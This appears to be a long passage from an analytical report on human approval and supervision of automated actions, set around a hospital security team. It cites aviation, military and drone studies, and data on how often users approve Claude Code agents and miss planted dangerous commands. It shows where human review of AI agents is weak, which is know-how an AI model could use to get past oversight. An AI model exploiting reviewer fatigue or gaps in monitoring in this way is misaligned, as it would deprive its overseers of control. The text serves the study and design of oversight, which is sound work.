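*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) reports that when a pilot changes the landing runway, some flight computers also delete every altitude restriction already entered for the descent. Pilots often overlook the deletion because they check the instruments for the changes they expect, and they do not expect this one. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page with the necessary information still failed to spot the error among its similar-looking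 numbers.

The same could easily happen at the hospital. Suppose the analyst rightly approves isolating the file server, but the playbook also disables every account that used the server that night, including the pharmacist's. The analyst confirms only that the server is offline, then moves on to the next alert.

Trusting a tool less does not help reviewers much if they cannot predict what to look for. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that low trust in the automation went with poorer detection of conflicts, as did high trust in the controllers.

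A well-known case of approval under time pressure is the American cruiser USS Vincennes's shooting down of an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, on 3 July 1988. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when its crew mistook the airliner for a fighter. With the captain's approval, the ship fired two missiles about seven minutes after the airliner took off, killing all 290 people on board. US Navy investigators concluded that the ship's Aegis combat system had worked properly and had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members had reported it descending towards the ship. The investigators blamed stress and said the crew had unconsciously distorted data to fit the attack they expected.

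The machine's data were right, so this was not automation bias. The captain was in the loop, but he learned about the aircraft largely from other people and had little time to check what they told him. An incident manager who approves a shutdown based on an analyst's description of the evidence over the phone is in a similar position.

### Ignoring correct advice

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service. A machine-learning model analysed emergency calls and estimated, second by second, whether the caller was describing a cardiac arrest. When the model detected a possible cardiac arrest, the software randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. Dispatchers could ignore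 the alert, but if they heeded it, they were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

Across all the calls it processed, the model recognised 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers, but its alerts did little to help them. The trial's main analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests that the model had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the 318 arrests with a visible alert, missing 22, and 90.5% of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*P* = .15). They were no faster with the alert either, although it appeared about 20 seconds before they recognised the arrest.

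The dispatchers had some reason for doubt, because about 82% of the alerts in the intervention group were false. Still, Blomberg and colleagues estimate that obeying every alert would have increased the number of ambulances dispatched by only 2.7%. When responding takes so few extra resources and a miss can be fatal, following an alert has the higher expected value even if the alert is usually wrong. But it might be right to ignore an equally unreliable tool that proposed shutting down a hospital's file server.

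The trial does not rule out a small benefit from the alerts. Dispatchers in the control group recognized 90.5% of cases, so even perfect obedience to the alerts could have added only 9.5 percentage points, and the researchers had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of 10. A rough 95% confidence interval for the benefit runs from −2 to +7 points, and even a small improvement would matter to the patients concerned. The dispatchers' 93.1% is close to the 95% of real cases that the hospital model assumed the analyst would approve, but the model's assumption about false cases looks optimistic.

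### Whether the pair beats either one alone

Skitka's students did better with an imperfect aid than without one, while the Danish dispatchers gained little from a model that outperformed them. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments to see whether a person and an AI together generally did better than whichever of them was better alone.

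On average the pair did worse, with a Hedges' *g* of −0.23. This measure expresses differences in standard deviations so that researchers can pool results from unlike tasks, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The losses came from tasks in which people chose between options (−0.27). In tasks in which people created something, such as text, the average was positive (0.19), but it was not clearly different from zero and was based on far fewer results.

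The pair tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This makes sense if people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to overrule advice about it.

Approving an isolation is a choice between options, so the meta-analysis counts against assuming that a reviewer will improve on a good tool. It doesn't settle the matter for incident response, because average accuracy weights mistakes roughly equally, and a hospital might accept more small errors to avoid a catastrophic one. An analyst may also know something the tool has no access to, such as that the administrator is replacing the backup system tonight. She is the better judge in those cases, so the relevant results are those for people who outperform the AI. The difficulty is recognising those cases among all the others.

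### How often people approve an AI agent's requests

AI coding agents now supply a great deal of data on approval, because many of them ask permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier company figure of 93%.

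A high approval rate does not by itself prove careless review, and Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. If *p* is now the share of requests that are sound, *s* the chance that a reviewer approves a sound one and *f* the chance that she approves a harmful one, her approval rate is

*p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*.

The approval rate alone can't distinguish a perfect reviewer from one who reads nothing. Suppose 97% of requests are sound. A perfect reviewer, with *s* = 1 and *f* = 0, approves 97% of all requests. A reviewer who rejects 3% at random without reading them also approves 97%, but on average she lets through 97% of the harmful ones.

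Telling them apart requires requests known to be harmful. Hyrax, a software blog, reports a test in which Anthropic planted dangerous commands among the requests. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers blocked roughly 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the hospital's analyst caught 13.6% of false alarms, the $34,000 break-even point would rise to about $173,000.

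Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison, because it published these results while making "auto mode", which relies on the classifier, the default for most individual and team subscriptions. Coding commands are also more frequent and routine than requests to isolate a hospital's server, which are rare and alarming. Claude Code's users do seem to engage more with bigger decisions. Hyrax notes that they reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, although a programmer may reject a plan because she wants something different, not because she noticed a danger.

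People may approve requests repeatedly out of habit or fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* also identifies pressure to deliver work as a reason, and cautions against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust. Some people stop reviewing individual requests altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage, users had let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

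Giving up approval can also be a deliberate change of role. New Claude Code users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, according to the technology site The Decoder. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They have moved from in the loop to on the loop, and at least some of them still monitor the agent.

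Changes over months are harder to interpret. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last tenth. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over a similar period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient.

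Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best. However, they had no direct measure of the code's quality, and if the agents improved, a careful reviewer would also approve more and comment less. In a statistical model that separated reviewing experience from calendar date, experience accounted for nearly all of the effect, which is evidence against general improvement in the agents. But the two are hard to separate because they increase together for any one reviewer. The median time between submission and review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because work was piling up rather than because people were reading more carefully.

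### Remedies and what they cost in time

Organisations that worry about weak review often add a second approver or a reminder to check. Skitka tested both in another experiment with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs on the same flight simulation. Some students saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. In training, some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, others learned that they had to, and others learned about automation bias and how to avoid it.

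Neither the second person nor the "Verify" prompt measurably changed either kind of error. Only the training about automation bias reduced commission errors, to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training and 3.31 for students taught that they must verify. Nothing reduced omission errors. Training is easy to recommend because it takes no time during an incident, but the trained students still obeyed 43% of the wrong instructions. The second students also had multiplication problems to solve, so a second analyst with no other task might be more useful.

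Making reviewers answer for their decisions may not reduce their errors either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on airline-type pilots in a simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of the experimental condition, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful in general.

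Other remedies change how long a review takes or how many requests arrive. The queue model from the previous section, in which one reviewer averages five minutes per request, roughly estimates how these changes affect the mean turnaround. The sizes of the changes are invented.

| Change | Turnaround at 6 requests an hour | Turnaround at 10 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
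| Deciding before seeing the advice adds a minute per review | 15 minutes | The backlog keeps growing |
| Evidence that is easier to check saves a minute per review | 7 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 30% fewer requests | 8 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Planted test cases add 5% more requests | 11 minutes | 40 minutes |

Deciding first means that the analyst sees the login, the deleted backups and the unknown program, chooses a response, and only then sees the tool's recommendation. If the two differ, she has to work out why. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises earlier research in which this kind of procedure reduced people's over-reliance on AI. It is demanding for a busy reviewer, as the table shows, so it suits rare, high-stakes actions better than routine ones. She also still depends on the evidence the tool selects. If the tool never retrieved the maintenance calendar, she will make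 both decisions without it.

Evidence that is quick to verify is the more attractive option because it can both save time and improve decisions. The research Liu and Gao review suggests that explanations can worsen over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task unaided. A link to the raw login record would therefore help the analyst more than three fluent paragraphs on why the login is suspicious.

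Reassuring claims may need such links the most. Liu and Gao tested how well language models, not people, find vulnerabilities in code using notes from an analysis program. False notes that a safety check was present reduced the models' detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, since the models tended to look for the check and find it. Having a model verify each note separately recovered 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and not statistically significant. People might behave differently, but if a SOC uses a second AI to vet the first one's recommendations, the second is likely to accept reassuring claims such as "no maintenance is scheduled tonight" too readily.

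The argument for sending fewer requests is that the testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5% as requests accumulated. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar decline among security analysts, who skim alerts by severity score or suppress whole categories when they receive a steady stream of poor ones. But the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue had much chance to set in. Sending fewer requests might therefore stop reviewers from getting worse but still leave them missing most dangerous commands.

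Asking for approval of a whole plan instead of each command in it reduces the number of requests. The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people read them. But the more steps a single approval covers, the more likely it is that one of them does something the reviewer did not expect, which is the problem Olson and Sarter found in the cockpit.

Planted test cases are false requests that the organisation mixes in with genuine ones, with a safeguard so that approving one has no effect. They are the only remedy here that measures *f* directly, but the measurement takes many cases. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If a SOC sees a few isolation requests a week and plants test cases at a rate of 5%, it would need years to collect enough for each analyst, so it would have to pool results across the team or run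 the tests as separate exercises. In an exercise, analysts know they are being tested and will probably read more carefully than they do on a real shift at 03:00.

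## How supervised automatic action works and how well supervisors intervene

With the analyst on the loop, nothing waits for her answer. The tool acts unless she stops it, so catching a mistake takes four steps:

1. noticing that something may be wrong,
2. understanding what the tool is doing and why,
3. deciding whether to let it continue, and
4. intervening while that still makes a difference.

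If any step fails, the mistake goes through. Suppose, using invented figures, that the tool is about to isolate a harmless server. The analyst notices the warning in 90% of such cases, understands half of those in time, makes the right decision in 90% of the cases she understands, and her cancellation works 95% of the time. She then stops 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95, or 38%, of wrongful isolations. If a louder alarm meant she never missed a warning, this would rise only to 43%. If clearer evidence meant she always understood in time, it would double to 77%. Research on supervision suggests that understanding is often the weak step.

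### How both windows can close too early

A supervisor can stop an action during the veto window or reverse it afterwards. For example, the hospital's 03:00 alarm might be false because the administrator is replacing the backup system and hasn't told anyone.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:00 | The tool warns that it will isolate the file server in two minutes |
| 03:01 | The analyst finishes with another alert and opens the warning |
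| 03:02 | The tool isolates the server |
| 03:05 | A nurse cannot open the updated medication list and uses last evening's printout |
| 03:06 | The analyst confirms that the backups are gone and telephones the administrator |
| 03:11 | The administrator calls back and explains |
| 03:13 | The analyst reconnects the server |

The veto window closed after she had spent a minute on the case. Everything she could have confirmed in that minute looked like an attack. A ten-minute window would also have closed before the administrator called back. Under the exponential model used earlier, the attacker would move during those ten minutes in 28% of real attacks.

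Reversal gave her more time, and she reached the right answer. Reconnecting the server takes seconds, but it does not undo a dose the nurse gave at 03:08 from an outdated list. The time left for a useful reversal therefore depends on the consequence, and may be hours for a delayed report but minutes for a drug chart.

Reversing an automatic action also takes more confidence than vetoing it. Before 03:02, the analyst could have cancelled the isolation because the evidence seemed weak. Afterwards, the same doubt can keep the server offline, because she has to be sure enough to reconnect a machine that may be carrying ransomware.

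### The out-of-the-loop performance problem

According to Endsley, a human-factors researcher, supervisors taking over from automation have trouble detecting that a system has failed and working out what state it is in. These two problems correspond to the first two steps of supervision.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend decisions, did some or all of the decision-making. They varied how much control people kept, then made the expert system fail. People with lower situation awareness, or understanding of what was happening, took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much control they had kept was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

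Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working through the task to passively receiving the result, though they also considered poor vigilance, excessive trust and changes in the feedback people received. A better dashboard may therefore not solve the problem for a hospital, because an analyst can read every line of the tool's investigation and still understand the case less well than if she had chosen which logs to search.

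Skill loss is a slower form of the same problem. An analyst can recover her awareness of one incident in minutes by reading the logs, if she still knows how to read them. If the tool has handled every routine case for a year, she has had little practice for the difficult ones, and a newly hired analyst may never have learned those skills. The experiment is evidence about lost awareness, but a single session on a navigation task cannot measure how fast security skills fade.

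Long quiet periods, such as those on a night shift, can also make supervisors bored and inattentive. In *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), volunteers had very little to do while supervising a simulated network of unmanned vehicles. They were distracted most of the time, and their attention declined by the hour. Their performance did not necessarily suffer, however, and the best performers either concentrated intensely or switched their attention in ways that kept them engaged.

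Supervisors can also make automation better. In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues found that human guidance improved their vehicle network's performance by up to 50%. The planning software looked only a few steps ahead and tended to neglect remote areas, so the operators directed vehicles there. People did not significantly improve tasks that needed fast, precise calculation. But the operators had a more active job than waiting for a chance to veto, because they gave the system goals throughout the mission. They also had to approve each weapon release, so they were in the loop for those actions.

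### Better in routine work, worse after a failure

One navigation experiment cannot show how general the problem is, but Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it took over a later stage of the work, such as choosing an action, or did more within the same stage.

The original papers rarely reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau. This correlation runs from −1 to +1 and measures how consistently one ranking follows another. A tau of +1 would mean that every increase in automation came with a better result, however small the improvement.

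| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau as automation increased |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance but worse performance after the automation failed. The correlation with workload was not statistically significant, and the correlation with situation awareness only just was. Endsley and Kiris's experiment had some of the strongest negative correlations, with a tau of −0.84 for both performance after the failure and situation awareness.

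Performance after a breakdown fell most sharply between the second stage, analysing information, and the third, selecting an action. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, the correlation was +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The second figure is less reliable because, judging by the individual results, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and some of the meta-analysts had run both. It is plausible that people handle a breakdown better when they have been choosing the actions themselves, since choosing makes them think about the situation, but two experiments are little evidence for a general rule.

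If the boundary is real, the hospital crosses it whether or not the tool waits for approval, because the tool selects isolation in both cases. Requiring approval would therefore not remove the problem, but showing the analyst the evidence without a recommendation, as Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman advise for unreliable aids, might reduce it.

The results also concern complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the work by hand, so they apply most directly when the tool goes offline. In a wrongful containment, the tool keeps running and gives no sign that anything is wrong. That probably makes the error harder to notice, although the supervisor only has to reverse one action rather than take over the whole job.

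Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should base design principles on observations of real settings. Students took part in most of the 18 experiments, which supports this doubt. But the three studies with expert participants in realistic simulations did not show a clearly different pattern.

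### How long people take to regain control

The largest collection of takeover times comes from research on automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) analysed 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The paper measured takeover time from a takeover request or a critical event, such as an obstacle ahead, to the driver's first intervention by braking, steering or pressing a button.

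The average across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds. Averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which isolates the effect of one change.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the deadline | 1.35 seconds longer |
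| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Taking over for the second time instead of the first | 1.00 second shorter |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of staying alert | 1.19 seconds longer |
| A request with sound instead of a visual-only one | 1.41 seconds shorter |

The last two rows rest on five or fewer studies each. The first shows that drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, so takeover time is not a pure measure of ability. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, credits the meta-analysis with finding that a longer time budget also improves the quality of the takeover. However, Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, state that the meta-analysis covered only takeover time. The meta-analysis cites the claim about quality as the conclusion of an earlier review of 11 studies.

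Drivers' response times do not carry over to a SOC. A driver who looks up can see the road and already knows how to steer, whereas an analyst has to reconstruct an invisible event from logs, perhaps on a system she has never dealt with. Touching the brake is comparable only to opening the notice at 03:01, before the analyst has understood it. The effects of distraction, practice and audible alerts are more likely to carry over, though their sizes may well differ.

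The spread of the times matters too. Martens and Zhang warn that some people take much longer than the average, and that collisions come from these outliers. In the study with the 60-second countdown, the standard deviation was about half the average. Suppose that an analyst needs four minutes on average to understand a case, with the same relative spread and a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow cases. If a hospital measured this average in exercises and used it as the veto window, the window would close too early in about 41% of cases. It would have to last nearly eight minutes to be long enough for 95% of them.

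### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, illustrates these problems when the automation is fast and the target may be friendly. Its radar tracks objects and its computer classifies them. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must order a launch, while in automatic mode the system can engage a threat unless the crew stops it. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the manufacturer, Raytheon, describing "automated operations" with "man-in-the-loop (human) override". Despite that label, an operator who can only override an automatic launch is on the loop.

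During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) lists a British Tornado on 23 March, whose two crew members died, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, whose pilot died. On 25 March, a Patriot radar illuminated an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar, but nobody was hurt. Shootdowns of friendly aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the campaign.

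In the first case, the crew's display showed the Tornado, which was returning to base, as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) diving towards them. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that the aircraft's identification signal had not registered as friendly. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew could not see the wider picture of friendly air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The crew were in the loop for this launch, but the incorrect display and the short deadline gave them little chance to discover the mistake.

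The second case came closer to automatic action. According to Paul Scharre's history of autonomous weapons, *Army of None* (2018), a false track of an incoming ballistic missile appeared while the launchers were on standby, and a commander ordered them to be made ready, apparently as a precaution. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without a separate order. The commander did not realise that taking the launchers off standby amounted to a decision to shoot. A security team could make the same mistake by reconnecting a disabled response tool that still has isolations queued.

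In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, found that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That design suited heavy missile attacks, but the Iraqis fired few missiles while coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties. With so many friendly flights, even a very small rate of misidentification could lead to a shootdown. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training.

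The same arithmetic applies in a SOC, where a tool that wrongly isolates a machine in one of every 100,000 harmless events will do so ten times a day if it examines a million such events daily.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Army's assessment of the human role in the shootdowns. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* recounts that the team found "no surprises", because the crews had done what their training and command culture encouraged. The team's first recommendation was to redesign battle management around effective operator control. In *Controlling armed robots*, Hawley identifies the core problem as brittleness, meaning that automation cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases, and says inadequate crew training made it worse. He also notes that the Army was slowly backing away from the fully automatic mode after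 25 years of experience.

These conclusions show that a right to override does little good when training and displays give the crew no reason to use it. Automatic action may still be justified, because a ballistic missile may leave too little time for anything else.

### What users of AI agents do

The best recent data on supervising AI agents come from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with around 750 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, about twice the rate for new users. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

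Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them. This interpretation fits the pattern well, and the rise in interruptions would be hard to explain if experienced users simply stopped paying attention.

Like the approval rate, though, the interruption rate cannot measure how well users supervise. Suppose 20% of turns go wrong. A user who interrupts 45% of those turns and no others has an interruption rate of 9%. A user who interrupts 9% of all turns at random has the same rate but catches only about 9% of the turns that go wrong. The rate also doesn't record whether the user interrupted before or after the harmful command.

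Many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In another 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone. Claude itself classified the reasons because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions.

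The rise with experience may have causes other than better supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that the product requires approval by default, so some of the shift may reflect people changing a setting they never liked. The study covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who used the product that heavily may have interrupted more than others from the start.

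The agent also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. These questions could help supervisors, who would otherwise have to notice every problem themselves. But the agent would not ask about a misunderstanding it had not detected, and Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

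Anthropic, which sells the agent, concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The study did not measure harm under either arrangement, so its data support the claim about friction better than the one about safety. Programmers also have advantages that a SOC lacks. The agent's median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and programmers can test code before releasing it, whereas isolating a file server affects the wards immediately.

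### Helping supervisors intervene

An exception alert draws the supervisor's attention to unusual actions and leaves routine ones in a log. The driving studies suggest that the alert should make a sound, since a silent notice on a second screen is easy to miss. Choosing the exceptions is difficult, because a tool that flags only low-confidence cases will not flag high-confidence mistakes, like the one that put a missile on the Patriot crew's display. Some alerts should therefore be triggered regardless of the tool's judgement, for example when it acts on a machine listed as one the wards rely on, or when it has isolated more than ten machines in an hour.

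Limits on the number of actions per supervisor guard against overload, which delays actions that need approval but lets actions with a veto window go ahead unexamined. Suppose checks take two minutes on average, actions arrive at random, and any notice the supervisor cannot open at once expires. The share she examines is then 1/(1 + *a*), where *a* is the number of actions per hour multiplied by the average length of a check in hours (here 1/30). This follows from the Erlang loss formula for one server, which telephone engineers used to calculate how many calls would find the line busy.

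| Automatic actions per hour | Share that one supervisor examines |
|---|---|
| 6 | 83% |
| 15 | 67% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 60 | 33% |

At 30 actions an hour, the hospital could truthfully report that a person supervises every isolation, although half of them take effect before she has looked. A cap of six an hour would keep the share she looks at in time above 80%. But a real attack on 40 machines would reach the cap within minutes, so the hospital has to decide in advance what the tool should do with the other 34. Holding them for approval would slow containment when speed matters most, while lifting the cap would abandon supervision when the tool is most active.

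In periodic manual work, analysts handle some incidents from the first alert to the choice of response without seeing the tool's recommendation. Endsley and Kiris attribute the loss of awareness to passive processing, which suggests that manual work would help analysts stay aware. The practice might also slow their loss of skill. There is little direct evidence for periodic manual work in security. A SOC can limit the drawbacks by using low-risk alerts or replaying old incidents, though replays don't improve an analyst's awareness of current network activity.

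The evidence for drills is somewhat stronger. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, a large improvement given that the average takeover took 2.72 seconds. But the second takeover usually came soon after the first, so the result does not show whether a hospital drill would still help months later.

A useful drill would wrongly isolate a test server without warning, then separately time how long the analyst takes to notice, understand the mistake and reconnect the machine. If she notices in one minute but needs 15 to understand the mistake, a louder alarm will not help much. Another drill would switch the tool off for a shift to test whether the team can still investigate without it. In both drills, the slowest results deserve more attention than the average.

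## Experiments and field comparisons that test the two arrangements against each other

The pilots, programmers and missile crews described so far did different jobs, so their records cannot show which arrangement works better for the same job. A fair comparison would keep the task, the people and the tool the same and change only whether the tool waits for approval. A few experiments, mostly with simulated drones, come close to this. One favours approval and another seems to favour automatic action with a veto, but their results conflict less than they first appear to.

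### Drones under consent and exception

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people search for targets with up to four simulated remotely operated vehicles. They compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception, and varied the accuracy of the decision aid. According to Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, management by consent clearly outperformed the other two. It also gave operators the best situation awareness, but Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, report that a later experiment by Ruff's group showed no difference.

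Cummings and Mitchell base their paper on an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes the experiment in more detail. Twelve people, nine of them air force officers or trainee officers, each supervised four simulated drones with 19 targets to destroy in half an hour. The drones flew themselves, but the participants steered them around threats, changed the plan when orders changed, and answered questions from commanders in a chat window.

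The researchers gave three participants each version of the software.

| Version | What the software did | Who armed and fired the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed the schedule in a table | The participant |
| Passive | Drew the schedule as a coloured timeline | The participant |
| Active | Also highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested delaying particular targets | The participant |
| Super active | Drew the timeline and carried out the attacks | The software, after up to 30 seconds' notice in which the participant could veto |

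Only the super-active version is management by exception. Everybody did a quiet session with seven unexpected events and a busy one with 13.

In the busy session, the exception group scored significantly higher than the active group (*p* = 0.032) on a scale that rewarded completed objectives and penalised mistakes. It did not score significantly higher than the manual or passive groups, and no group had a significant lead in the quiet session.

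The exception group's drones also spent the least time waiting for attention. Mitchell and colleagues describe the difference from every other version as significant, but only the comparison with manual control (*p* = 0.022) meets their own threshold of 0.05. The comparisons with the active and passive versions had *p*-values of 0.053 and 0.078.

More surprisingly, given the out-of-the-loop problem, observers rated the exception group best at understanding what was going on. But the rating partly measures the automation. It counted how long drones waited at targets because the participant had lost track of them, and software that fires by itself shortens those waits even if the participant understands nothing. The two accounts of the experiment also disagree about which measure produced this result. Cummings and Mitchell attribute it to the participants' answers to questions about the mission.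 Mitchell and colleagues give the same *p*-values for the observers' ratings and say they dropped the questions because the two measures were inconsistent.

On average, the exception group answered the commanders' questions as slowly as the manual group and more slowly than the other two groups. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that it took extra mental effort to keep track of attacks the participants were not carrying out themselves.

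### The attacks on cancelled targets

In each session, commanders cancelled a few targets by chat message, with an audible alert, and the participant had to prevent those attacks. Under management by exception, the software would fire if the participant missed or forgot the message.

The report's executive summary warns that participants using the exception version caused more "catastrophic events" by destroying cancelled targets, and Cummings and Mitchell see evidence of automation bias in these events. The numbers are too small to support either claim. The 12 participants destroyed eight cancelled targets in total, seven of them in the busy session, and the difference between versions was far from significant (*p* = 0.878).

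The manual group also destroyed more cancelled targets than the passive and active groups did. Its members armed and fired the weapons themselves, so they cannot have made these mistakes by trusting the software to fire correctly. Both groups may have been too busy to take in the cancellations, which arrived by chat, since they were the slowest to answer chat messages. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't require automation bias, but with eight errors it is also speculative.

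Even so, a missed message leads to a wrongful attack in different ways in the different versions. The drone always flies to its next scheduled target by itself, but a manual participant who has missed the message still has to arm and fire the weapon, while in the exception version the attack goes ahead if the participant does nothing. Exception participants also had many notices to check. With one notice for arming and another for firing at each of 19 targets, there were 38 in half an hour, or one every 47 seconds. If each notice stayed open for the full 30 seconds and no two overlapped, a participant would have had a veto to consider for 63% of the session, on top of her other work.

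Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may not be feasible where a wrongful action could do severe harm, such as releasing a weapon, even if it improves overall performance. They consider it more suitable for tasks such as reconnaissance. The experiment adds little support for this conclusion, which also follows from the expected-value model of the hospital's server, where approval becomes worthwhile as the harm from a wrongful action increases.

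### Mixing levels of automation in one job

Gloria Calhoun and her colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory studied the effects of automating one part of a job more than the next. *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises the experiments. When new photography requests came in, participants divided them among several simulated drones and then planned new routes. The researchers set each task to either low automation, which required more manual selections, or high automation, which did many of the steps for the participant.

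People completed both tasks faster when the tasks had the same level of automation than when one was high and the other low. They reported a fairly low workload, so the researchers repeated the experiment with harder and more frequent tasks. Performance on several tasks was again better when the levels matched. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors, in which a person acts on a false belief about what the automation is set to do.

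The low and high settings differed in how much work the participant did as well as in who authorised it, so these were not clean comparisons of consent and exception. But mode errors are a plausible danger for a SOC whose tool isolates laptops automatically but asks before isolating servers. An analyst who has watched it cut off five laptops could assume that the infected server is offline too, when the request still needs her approval.

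### Why the results conflict

Unlike Ruff, Narayanan and Draper's 2002 experiment, the MIT experiment did not test consent. In its active version, the software gave advice about the schedule and participants fired the weapons by hand, so they had no attacks to approve. This is level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Consent is level 5, which Mitchell and colleagues left out because they thought it too similar to the versions on either side. Cummings and Mitchell still treat the active version as the nearest equivalent to consent when they contrast their results with the 2002 results.

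The active version's poor score also has little to do with approval. Its highlighting drew participants' attention to busy periods up to 15 minutes ahead, which they tried to smooth out by asking commanders to postpone targets. Predictions for the next five minutes were highly likely to come true and those for 10 to 15 minutes ahead much less likely, but participants under stress treated them all as equally likely. They also kept asking for last-minute postponements that commanders were almost certain to refuse, and neglected the drones that needed immediate attention. The result is little evidence against approval steps, though it is a good reason to be careful with a security dashboard that predicts where an intruder will go next.

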